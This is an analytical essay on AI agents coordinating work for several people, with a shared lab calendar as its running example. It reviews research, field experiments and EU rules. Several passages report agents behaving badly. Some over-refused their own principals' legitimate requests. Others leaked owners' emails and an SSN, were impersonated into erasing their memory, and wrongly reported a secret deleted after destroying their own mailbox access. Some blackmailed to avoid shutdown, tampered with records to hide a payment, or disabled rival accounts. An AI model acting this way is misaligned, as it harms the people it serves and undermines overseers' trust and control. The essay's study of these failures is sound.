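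Another language model played the counterparty, using repeated questions, flattery, ultimatums and invented urgency. Nine of the 13 models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, GLM-4.6 in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. These last three rarely leaked anything, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked them among the best. They failed mainly by refusing legitimate requests, including their own principal's. GPT-5.2 got its perfect privacy score in Muses-Bench in much the same way. Most of the models tested are older, so the ranking is of little use to a company choosing one now.

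Li and Shi tried to fix the failures with a prompt containing seven rules, such as treating the counterparty as a stranger whose claims nobody can verify. In a single run of each model, the nine better models failed about 15% of the time on average with or without the rules, while the failure rate of the three that refused too much rose from about 60% to 75%. The rules made the agent refuse its own principal's requests in 9 of 12 test cases, but this fell to 3 of 12 when the software labeled each message as coming from the principal or a third party.

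Li and Shi conclude from these and other experiments, including several attempts to retrain small models, that the trade-off between leaking and refusing is a structural limit. That conclusion seems too strong, since most of the retraining used models with 8 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 beat Claude Sonnet 5 on both privacy and usefulness in Muses-Bench. One of the two works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate on customers' behalf.

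The position Li and Shi describe fits an agent that negotiates lab equipment prices with a supplier, but not the agent that keeps the lab calendar. Sales and Security are both the calendar agent's principals, so treating either as a hostile stranger would be a mistake. The head of Security is a principal when she asks for the March week, but a third party when she asks why a Product engineer is away. The agent would therefore need labels that depend on the matter as well as the person, as scoped authority does.

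### Agents with owners, email and a shared chat server

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, persistent memory and access to a Discord chat server, where other people could message it. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes eleven main cases, most of them failures.

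The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not seem clearly harmful. They ran commands, moved files and looked things up at their owners' expense, without asking the owners first. In one case, a researcher complained to an agent about a lost message and claimed to be short of time. The agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine of them.

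Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, the agent forwarded it with the number included. The agent seems to have recognized the number as sensitive only when the request named it. Gupta and colleagues' agents had the same trouble with private details attached to useful facts.

In the most striking case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner gave it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password confidential and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it offered to reset its entire email setup, and she agreed. The agent then reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still on the provider's server. The agent had only destroyed its own access to the mailbox, which its owner had to restore by hand.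 Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent could have asked the researcher to change the password.

A promise of confidentiality can thus lead an agent to harm the person it works for. The lab agent might cause a milder version of this harm if Security asks it to keep a flaw secret and it starts deleting calendar entries that would reveal the flaw. The agent would be safer if it could promise only not to mention something, and had to ask a record's owner before deleting the record.

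The agent also did not reliably verify who was messaging it. When a researcher changed his display name to match an owner's, the agent noticed because the account number was still his. In a new private conversation, it did not check the number and let him erase its memory and instructions. A company can largely prevent this by having its software verify each sender's account before the model reads the message.

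These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures, did not record every unsuccessful attempt and kept changing their approach until something worked. Several people had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. If a trick works 2% of the time and twenty people each try it ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%, assuming the attempts are independent. A published success is therefore possible whether the agents' failure rate is very low or very high. The agents also resisted some attacks, including requests to forge an email's sender and to alter stored messages.

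The setup made trouble more likely. The agents ran on OpenClaw, personal-assistant software whose security guidance warns against use by several people. Shapira and colleagues ignored that advice and gave the agents unrestricted access to their own machines. The study is better evidence about what happens when people share a personal agent than about products built for teams. But employees can easily add a personal agent to a group chat, and some will probably do it without reading the guidance.

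### When an agent acts against the people it works for

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in invented companies where they could read sensitive email and send messages without approval. Each model had a harmless business goal, but then faced replacement or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with the goal. Models from across the industry sometimes turned against the company, for instance by blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown. Those models are now old, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the blackmail tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a small outside rerun of two of the scenarios, which produced no harmful action in 48 attempts. This is weak reassurance, because the scenarios are public and newer models may recognize them. Anthropic's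 report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, gave this as a reason not to trust the model's results on such tests.

Lynch and colleagues therefore wrote new scenarios. In one, the founder of a failing company asks the agent on his laptop to clean up a file that records a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records to hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 warned investors from the founder's laptop without his permission. Lynch and colleagues argue that it should have refused to help and done nothing more, which is also what OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules call for. They deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these counts don't predict how often agents would do this at work.

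The request is an ordinary one, though. The head of Sales might ask the lab agent to "tidy up" the entry showing that Sales gave away its week in March. The agent would have to recognize that the record also belongs to the other teams, and that one principal can't authorize a change that deceives the rest. A company can avoid relying on the model's judgment by letting the agent add entries to the ledger but not change or delete old ones.

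## Simulations comparing one shared coordinator with an agent for each person

A company that doesn't want one agent to serve several people can instead give each person a personal agent. In the March dispute, the three teams' agents would settle the week by messaging one another. Paliskara and colleagues mention one existing product, OpenAI's "dots", which are personal agents that operate in a workspace their users share with colleagues.

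### What each arrangement gains and loses

A shared agent can compare the three teams' reasons directly, while personal agents have to pass them on and may leave out the one that matters. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of this with four agents that had to decide together. The evidence they all held pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. One model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85% of runs, so the disadvantage of separate agents may not be permanent.

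However, information that a personal agent doesn't share can't leak. Product's agent can tell the others that the lab is free on Tuesday without mentioning the engineer's medical appointment, which they don't need to know about.

Personal agents also have simpler loyalties, since none of them has to choose between colleagues. But Sales's agent then has an incentive to hold out for the plan that is best for Sales, even if it hurts the company. Agents may also mistake a conflict of interest for hostility. *When AI Agents Clash* describes three Claude agents that had incompatible instructions for the same software project and didn't know about each other. They assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began disabling rival accounts.

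If a shared agent crashes, leaks information or has a bias, all three teams suffer. It also gains influence because every team coordinates through it. A faulty personal agent should hurt only its own user, but that protection disappears when any agent can commit the whole group. If Sales's agent books the lab by mistake, for example, Security still loses its week there.

### Four settings with something to share

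Paliskara and colleagues used 77 scenarios with simulated users to compare three arrangements: a single coordinator agent serving everyone, an agent for each user that could message the other agents, and an agent for each user that could not.

| Setting | Scenarios | What the users share | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | 25 | A budget for one night's jobs | Value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible |
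| Clinic | 24 | An appointment calendar | Urgent patients get in on time, and anyone they displace gets a new slot |
| Personal assistant | 25 | A group food order or booking | The final order respects one user's particular request |
| Software release | 3 | Testing time before a deadline | Value of the changes that make the release |

The coordinator did better in all four settings, and teams that couldn't exchange messages failed completely in two of them. On the cluster, the coordinator outscored the messaging team in 102 of 122 comparisons, each of which tested one model on one scenario. For the software release, it did so in all six comparisons. The values of the jobs are somewhat arbitrary, but the results barely changed when Paliskara and colleagues replaced them with random values in the same order of priority.

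The gap was large in the personal assistant setting. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator respected the request in 88% of runs, while the messaging team did so in 44%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner on a $92 budget. Darius, who has celiac disease, has written a note asking the team not to buy him the expensive certified gluten-free dishes, because two plain side dishes will do. An order that follows the note costs $91.90, which leaves almost no room for error.

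Darius's personal agent can read that note, and the other three agents know about it only if his agent tells them. The coordinator can read everyone's notes from the start, including the one about Darius's health. The comparison therefore changes both the number of decision makers and how much each one knows. In an office, the coordinator would have this extra information only if employees let it read their notes, and those who have seen an agent repeat their private remarks may refuse.

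The clinic scenarios also favor the coordinator by design, because Paliskara and colleagues kept only those in which a coordinator running Claude Sonnet 5 could succeed 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to separate coordination failures from plain inability, but it probably makes the coordinator's advantage larger than it would be on an ordinary morning at a clinic.

### Why the separate agents did worse

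The reasons differed between settings. On the cluster, many agents stopped taking part as teams grew. In 96% of runs with sixteen GPT-5.6 Terra agents, none tried to do anything in the last third of the night.

In the clinic, part of the problem was scattered information. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to move a routine test. His daughter later mentions to a different desk that he has started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test that same day. Teams using Claude Sonnet 5 missed the deadline for 13% of urgent patients when one caller gave all the facts and 55% when the facts were scattered like this. Teams using Claude Opus 5 missed it for 24% and 25%, so scattering the facts made little difference, but they did worse than the Sonnet 5 teams when one caller gave all the facts.

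The food orders often went wrong because of timing. In nearly every completed order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message had arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. The software delivered messages only between an agent's turns, so an agent could place the order while the message was still waiting. Orders met the request in 56% to 68% of cases when it had arrived in time, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not.

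This part of the gap is fairly easy to fix. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. Written house rules helped less. They raised the share of respected requests from 44% to 58% for Opus 5, but agents still regularly changed other people's items without asking.

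Appointing a lead agent made no difference for food orders, where being the lead only meant being the one agent allowed to press the checkout button. On the cluster, the lead in effect restored a hub by working out how to spend the whole budget. This improved the team's score by 0.13 to 0.57 of the best possible score, even in versions where the lead could only advise. Some of this gain may come from the lead's instructions, which told it to put the budget where it would do the most good. Controlling the last step seems to help little when the agent doesn't know what everyone needs.

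Separate agents also use more tokens. In one pass through the 74 scenarios outside the software release, messaging teams of Claude Opus 5 used about 3.4 billion tokens, out of roughly 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together.

### Did the shared agent treat people fairly?

The cluster score counts the total value of finished work, so it can't be used to answer this. In one scenario, four users want 288 million tokens of computing but have a budget of 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for a product launch and need 72 million. Viktor's ten jobs are for a research paper and need 54 million. Omar has routine checks, and Rosa has a project that can wait until Friday. One plan that fits the budget finishes all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, and gives Omar and Rosa nothing. Its score is probably close to the best possible.

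A standard measure of evenness is Jain's index:

$$J = \frac{(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2}{n\,(x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2)}$$

Here $x_i$ is what user $i$ gets. The index is 1 when every user gets the same amount and $1/n$ when one user gets everything. If $x_i$ is the share of user $i$'s jobs that finish, the plan above gives the four users shares of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so its index is 0.45. The minimum for four users is 0.25. Paliskara and colleagues also use this index, but they don't state how the coordinator and the team compare on it.

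An uneven result can be fair. Rosa wrote that Friday was "genuinely fine", and Omar told his agent to drop as many jobs as it needed to. It would be unfair if Omar's work mattered as much as Nadia's and he was only more modest about it. The other settings are slightly more favorable to the coordinator. Success in the clinic requires a new slot for any patient who loses one, and the personal assistant test checks whether one person's unusual wish survives in a group order. Neither measures whether the same people lose week after week, and Security would want to know that about the lab.

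### A manager is not enough

The coordinator in those simulations did all the work itself. The experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* show that a coordinator that divides work among others can lose track of the overall project. One agent acted as project manager and split a programming task among eight coders, and the researchers compared the team's program with one written by a single agent running the same model. They tested five Claude models, running each about 30 times in each arrangement.

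In the main task, the program decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program is instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. It can't do both, so it has to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. With 28 cases among 100 patients, it has to treat at least 27 people to meet the 95% target, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

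With some models, teams caught far fewer cases than single agents did. The drop was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, 3 points, while the others dropped 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from one agent's behavior, or from the same team's results on another task.

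The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Coders tested their own part and often never ran the whole program on patient data. Those who noticed a problem were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to somebody else. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average across models. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

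This is good evidence, with two reservations. The AI model that labeled those behaviors knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support every label with a quote from the transcript. The same behaviors also explained the gap much less well on the news task.

Several obvious remedies failed to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. Telling coders to report any concern to the manager also fell short, perhaps because coders who never test the whole program have nothing to report.

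Two changes worked better. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the right to change anyone's files, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work raised it by 15 points, apparently by making each coder more cautious. Together they raised it by 32 points and were the most reliable remedy in both programming tasks. The combination also worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals, which an AI judge scored for ethics.

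All the agents in these experiments had the same goal, unlike Sales and Security. A company could still apply the result to the lab by making one agent or person responsible for ensuring that the prototype is safe to ship, with the power to change any team's booking to do so.

### Agents with no common superior

Agents can have a named lead only if someone has the authority to name one. Suppose a customer's agent and Security's agent both want the lab in March. They work for different companies, so no manager can overrule both. For such cases, *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a five-layer protocol, which is a set of rules for messages between agents.

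In the session layer, each agent identifies itself and receives a role. In the intent layer, before acting, it announces what it plans to do and lists the resources it will use. A program called the session coordinator compares these lists, finds the March week on both and sends out a conflict report. In the conflict layer, each agent acknowledges, accepts or disputes the report. The governance layer determines who may settle the conflict, and a dispute can go to an arbiter, who may be human. If nobody settles it before a deadline, the software freezes the week so that neither agent can book it. The operation layer handles the booking and rejects any change based on an outdated version of the calendar.

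The protocol finds only the overlaps that agents declare. If Security's agent announces that it will "test the prototype" but doesn't list the lab, the program detects no conflict. A freeze also favors whoever loses least from an empty lab.

In one demonstration, Alice's agent was going to fix a security flaw in some files that Bob's agent was going to tidy up. When asked separately, both agents said the security fix should go first. Both ran on Claude and the priority was fairly obvious, so the result is little evidence of how agents would handle harder disputes.

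Qian and colleagues also timed three agents reviewing connected pieces of software. With the protocol, the review took 27 seconds instead of 132, and the time agents spent waiting or redoing work fell from 69 seconds to 3. But this was a single run, and the agents in the slower version worked one after another. Much of the gain therefore comes from letting them work at the same time, which an ordinary group chat would also allow. The comparison did not cover the quality of the reviews.

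Even this design has a hub, the session coordinator. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that it is a single point of failure, and while it is down, agents must not change anything they share. It has less influence than a coordinator agent because it detects conflicts but doesn't decide who wins.

### Users who never push back

The simulated users are unusually cooperative. Rosa volunteers that her project can wait, and she doesn't learn that people who say so get nothing. A real person might learn this and call their next project urgent. Exaggeration like this would hurt both arrangements, but a coordinator that takes everyone's word would lose much of the advantage it gets from seeing all the requests together.

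Real employees also have a history with each other. Each cluster scenario lasts one night and each clinic scenario one morning, so nobody can give up a slot in January in return for one in March. Such trades might help personal agents most, since they give each side a reason to keep its word. Real colleagues can also settle matters in person when software fails. If the heads of Sales and Security have lunch together, the gap between the two arrangements may be much smaller than in a simulation where all communication goes through the agents.

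## Field experiments and surveys on software that helps or directs workers

Unlike the simulated users in those experiments, real employees lose patience with agents and suspect them of favoritism. Several field experiments have measured how employees behave when software takes over part of their work. In some, the software helped people read, write or develop ideas, and in others it decided who did which task. None tested a coordinator agent, but they are relevant to the lab because the agent is useful only if people change how they work together and accept its decisions.

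### Habits that one worker can change alone

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the email, meeting and document software they already used. It could summarize a chain of emails, draft a reply or list the follow-up tasks from a video call. Nobody had to use it. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on each activity, but the researchers did not see what anyone wrote.

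| Weekly measure | Before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours in blocks free of email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hours in video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Regular users are workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. About 36% of workers became regular users because they had access. Dividing the 1.3 hours saved through access by that share gives about 3.6 hours saved through regular use. This assumes that only regular users saved time, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved some.

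Regular users answered about as many emails as before in 31% less time. Their meeting time showed no clear change, although people used Copilot more in Microsoft's meeting software than in any other program. The estimate is compatible with anything from a minute or two less to about 24 minutes more in meetings per week, so the experiment was large enough to make a substantial saving unlikely.

Dillon and colleagues think the difference depends on who has to agree to a change. A worker can decide alone to read a summary instead of forty emails, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten the Monday meeting. Consistent with this explanation, people with access became slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which requires nobody's consent.

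*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, suggests another explanation. If Copilot makes live meetings more effective, people may move more work into them, such as brainstorming, and use up the time they saved. Dillon and colleagues found little change in the types of meetings people attended. This counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since they couldn't observe what people did in the meetings.

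Teams in which everyone has the assistant would be a better test. Dillon and colleagues compared workers who had more colleagues with Copilot to workers who had fewer, and found no significant differences. But even in the half with more, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot on average, which is probably too few to change how a team runs its meetings.

Use of the assistant also varied widely between employers, from an average of 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, while the worker's own earlier habits explained 12%. Dillon and colleagues couldn't tell why firms differed, but training and management are likely reasons. If a company installs a lab agent but leaves staff to adopt it on their own, they may keep booking the lab by email.

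If Sales, Security and Product each had Copilot, they would get through their emails about the March week faster but would still have to meet. A coordinator agent is meant to change the habits that did not change in this experiment, so the time saved on email is poor evidence that it would succeed. Copilot in 2023 and 2024 was also much weaker than the agents of late 2026. A newer agent could propose canceling the Monday meeting and circulate the decisions in writing, but people would still have to agree to stop meeting.

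### AI as a partner in a shared task

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment on cooperation between departments at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. For one working day, 791 professionals worked on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side.

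One person with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two people without it. Research staff working without AI leaned toward technical solutions and commercial staff toward commercial ones, but both groups proposed more balanced solutions when they used AI.

This is encouraging for companies whose departments don't understand one another, but a coordinator needs to know what each department is doing and has planned. An engineer in Product could ask such an assistant what a salesperson would want from a prototype and get a good answer, but wouldn't learn that Sales has already invited a customer for March. The assistant also helped people mainly to come up with better ideas rather than to choose better among them, while the lab has to choose among existing plans. And people who can get the commercial point of view from software may eventually talk to their commercial colleagues less,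 which a one-day experiment can't detect.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* also cites a laboratory study in which an AI was better than the humans at a specific task, but the teams that included it did worse overall because trust and coordination suffered.

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI more freedom. They recruited 2,234 people online and randomly paired each with another person or an AI agent to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Like a human partner, the agent could send messages, edit text and choose or generate images in the shared workspace. The teams made 11,024 ads.

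Teams of a human and an AI produced 50% more ads per worker than pairs of humans and wrote better text. Human pairs chose better images, but that result may no longer hold because the agent generated its images with DALL-E 3, a model from 2023. The researchers then showed the ads about 5 million times on the social network X, and ads from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall. Ads with better text got more clicks, and ads with better images cost less per click.

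People delegated 17% more work to an AI than to a human partner, made 62% fewer edits to the text themselves, and sent 18% fewer social and emotional messages. Ju and Aral point out that people hesitate to give work to a colleague because it may seem unfair and they will owe a favor in return. Those worries are weaker with software. Someone at the company who would never ask a colleague to rearrange three teams' schedules might readily ask the lab agent, so the agent could end up handling more of these changes than a human coordinator would.

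The ads made with AI were also more alike, and teams that delegated more produced more uniform ads. The researchers did not control how much people delegated, so the link between delegation and uniformity may partly reflect the kind of person who delegates more. Still, the greater uniformity of the human–AI teams' ads fits the earlier worry that many copies of one agent will share the same bias.

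In the Procter & Gamble and Ju and Aral experiments, the AI was an assistant or a partner and did not coordinate people. Everyone it worked with at any one time wanted the same thing, either a good proposal or a good ad, so it never had to disappoint one person to satisfy another.

### Software that decides who does what

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, studied how people react when software gives them work. They ran a 15-day experiment with the Chinese company Alibaba in a warehouse where workers collect products from the shelves according to "pick lists". A random half of the workers got their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm to distribute them, and the other half got theirs from a human distributor.

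The same rule determined who got which list in both groups, so the software's assignments could not have been better. Yet workers who got their lists from the software rated the process about one standard deviation fairer. If ratings follow a bell curve, about five in six of them rated it fairer than the average worker in the other group did. They also picked products 16% to 18% faster. The effects persisted after the first day, and the main results held up in a second experiment with other warehouse workers.

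The benefit therefore came from what workers thought of the process. Workers who get a bad list from a person may suspect favoritism, but few suspect a machine of it. This trust could be a problem in the lab, because if the agent does favor Sales, Security may take longer to notice than it would with a human coordinator.

Other studies of AI managers have had mixed results. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes studies in which productivity rose when workers valued AI's consistency, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased. It also warns that laboratory experiments often lack important features of real AI management.

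*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment on whether software assigns work well. Peru's environmental enforcement agency randomly divided 95 legal analysts into two groups. Managers chose the cases for one group, and an algorithm chose them for the other. The 1,405 cases had strict legal deadlines and lapsed if they ran past them.

The algorithm was a conventional optimization program without a language model. In simplified form, it solved this problem:

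$$\text{maximize } \sum_{i}\sum_{a} v_i\,x_{ia} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i t_i\,x_{ia} \le T_a \ \text{ for every analyst } a$$

Here $x_{ia}$ is 1 if analyst $a$ gets case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and each case goes to only one analyst. Finishing case $i$ has value $v_i$, its expected time is $t_i$, and analyst $a$ has $T_a$ hours available. The expected time depends on how complex the case is, but not on who handles it.

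Analysts in the algorithm's group finished about 35% of their cases on time, compared with 40% in the managers' group. Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the difference to what managers knew about their staff, such as who wrote well, who knew the industry and who stayed reliable under pressure. Managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, which the algorithm did not do. The size of fines and the outcome of appeals were about the same in both groups, so the managers' group did not seem to work faster at the expense of quality.

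The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. If the choice between managers and the algorithm had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. The managers also had fewer analysts to assign than usual, so they may have chosen more carefully. And the algorithm assigned cases to 34 analysts whom the agency had not yet hired, so it couldn't have had any information about them. A newer system might avoid this handicap.

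In a milder intervention in the same experiment, analysts saw suggested completion dates for randomly chosen cases and were free to ignore them. The suggestions raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. This is a reason for the lab to let the agent suggest dates before giving it the power to assign people to tests, though the evidence for this effect is also weak.

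### What managers report

Software of this kind is already common. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). "Algorithmic management" means software that fully or partly automates tasks managers have traditionally done. The survey listed 15 such tools, including ones that allocate schedules, assign clients and track work speed.

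About 90% of managers in the United States said their firm used at least one of these tools, compared with 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. A firm counts even if its only tool is an ordinary scheduling program without AI, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many firms have AI coordinators.

About 60% of the managers said the tools improved their decisions, which the OECD attributes to more information, speed and autonomy. Nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common concern, reported by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. In addition, 27% couldn't follow the software's logic, and 27% worried about workers' health.

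These are managers' opinions about tools that they or their firms chose, and a survey of the workers managed with those tools might give quite different results. The gain in autonomy may also not carry over to the lab. A scheduling program that the head of Sales uses for her own staff extends what she can decide, but an agent she shares with Security and Product can overrule her request. Accountability is also harder to assign, because each of the three departments could say that the agent was following another's instructions.

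### Several goals instead of one

In both the warehouse and Peru experiments, a single employer decided what counted as success. Alibaba wanted products taken off the shelves, and the Peruvian agency wanted cases finished before they lapsed. The agency could set every $v_i$ itself because the analysts had no cases of their own to defend. The three teams in the March dispute would each set different values, so the two experiments can't show which arbitration rule is best or whether the losing team would accept it.

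A warehouse worker also can't get a lighter list from a fixed algorithm by writing it a vivid message, whereas the wording and order of requests can affect a language model's decisions. Once colleagues notice this, they may stop seeing the agent as impartial and start lobbying it as they would a manager. The fairness advantage in the warehouse might then shrink or disappear.

In another respect, the Peruvian result may understate how well AI agents could do. An agent that reads a team's messages could learn some of what the managers knew, such as who is good with difficult cases. It would sometimes misjudge people, as the models in SlackBench did, and it would miss whatever managers never write down, which may include their frankest opinions of their staff.

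A direct test would compare an AI coordinator with a human one in real offices and record which teams get their way. This is harder than testing an assistant because a coordinator serves everyone in a group, so researchers have to assign whole groups. Dillon and colleagues could assign each of their 7,137 workers separately because each had a personal copy of the tool. If three teams of ten shared a coordinator, the same workers would make only about 240 groups. Interviews like those Qadri and colleagues held with staff who shared a proactive agent are much easier to arrange but have no comparison group.

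### European law on automated task allocation

An agent that learned to match people to tasks the way Peru's managers did would raise legal questions in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies some uses of AI in employment as high-risk. These include monitoring or evaluating workers and making decisions about promotion, dismissal and the terms of someone's work. They also include allocating tasks based on a person's behavior or personal traits. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

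Those requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for employment on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline lists the new date as December 2, 2027, and shows that only one of the missing standards had appeared by October 2026.

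The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the categories might apply in practice. The Commission published them for comment in May 2026, so the details may change. Under the draft, denying leave or significantly changing someone's regular hours counts as a decision about the terms of their work. Everyday operational decisions don't count, such as allocating office space, which closely resembles giving the lab to Security instead of Sales.

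Whether an agent that assigns people to tasks counts as high-risk depends mostly on the criteria it uses. The lab agent is probably outside the high-risk category if it picks an engineer because she is free on Tuesday and has the required safety certificate, but probably inside it if it picks her because she answers messages quickly and rarely runs late. The draft gives a similar example of a law firm whose software distributes work according to lawyers' billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to email. Peru's managers considered similar qualities. A European company may therefore have to choose between an agent that doesn't use such knowledge and one that does but comes with high-risk obligations.

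An agent's memory can also put it in the same category. The agent that keeps the lab calendar will record when tests overrun. If it warns only the engineer that she is running late, this would probably count as support for her work under the draft, but if it regularly reports to her manager which engineers are slow, it is much closer to evaluating them.

The European Commission's draft counts a decision as the system's if a human formally makes it but relies significantly on the system's output, so a company can't avoid the rules by having a person click "approve". This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless the system profiles people. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either, because the draft assesses agents that act together for a high-risk purpose as one system.

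The classification depends on the purpose the vendor offers the system for, and a vendor may describe its agent as a general assistant for teams. But under Article 25 of the Act, a company that repurposes such a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. An administrator could do this without realizing it by adding "give urgent tests to the most reliable engineers" to the lab agent's instructions.

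The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further in protecting people from automated decisions, but it covers only work arranged through digital platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive gives them the right to get information about the automated systems that manage them, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

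Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). Even where the directive is in force, it would not help an engineer on the company's payroll who wants a human to review the lab agent's schedule. The OECD reports an active debate in Europe about whether to regulate algorithmic management more widely, while the United States relies on a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules.

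## An interview study of a coordinating agent used by more than 20 teams

Google researchers Qadri, Denton and colleagues studied a coordinating agent they call "Team Agent". It took part in workers' conversations, unlike the software that assigned work to the warehouse workers and legal analysts in those experiments. Over five months in the chats and documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company, it took part in over 41,000 conversational turns. Their September 2026 paper describes in detail how team members treated the agent in their ordinary work, but it can't show whether the teams worked better.

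### The agent and the people who described it

Teams added Team Agent to their group chats, where it read messages and answered questions. Without being asked, it also commented on shared documents, tagged people in bug reports, suggested meetings, reacted to messages with emoji and wrote to people privately. A coaching function, which the developers intended to keep communication healthy, sent people private notes about their tone. Some teams put one copy of the agent in several chats, with a shared memory.

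Private messages were opt-in, and each team could set a list of people the agent could contact. One participant still complained that nobody on the team had agreed to receive such messages. Qadri and colleagues explain that the safeguard depends on how a team's administrator sets up the list and what the other members are told about it. If one administrator adds the whole team, most members have not agreed to be contacted.

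In June and July 2026, three of the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, for about 45 minutes each. They spoke to 11 software engineers, three program managers, two research scientists and a product manager. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less, four of them for only a week, so many of their comments are first impressions.

The paper's co-authors include the agent's developers, who have a stake in its findings. The interviewers told participants that they had no part in building the agent and that the developers would not see identifiable raw data. The interviewers also did the analysis themselves. This arrangement probably made participants more candid, but co-authors normally have a say in how a paper presents its findings. Google has a commercial interest too. About two weeks after the study appeared, it announced a Gemini agent for companies that works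 across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365, as Sood reported in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (2026). Much of the paper describes failures, so it hardly reads as advertising, but it treats most of them as problems that better design and clearer rules could solve. An outsider might have spent longer on whether the teams needed such an agent at all.

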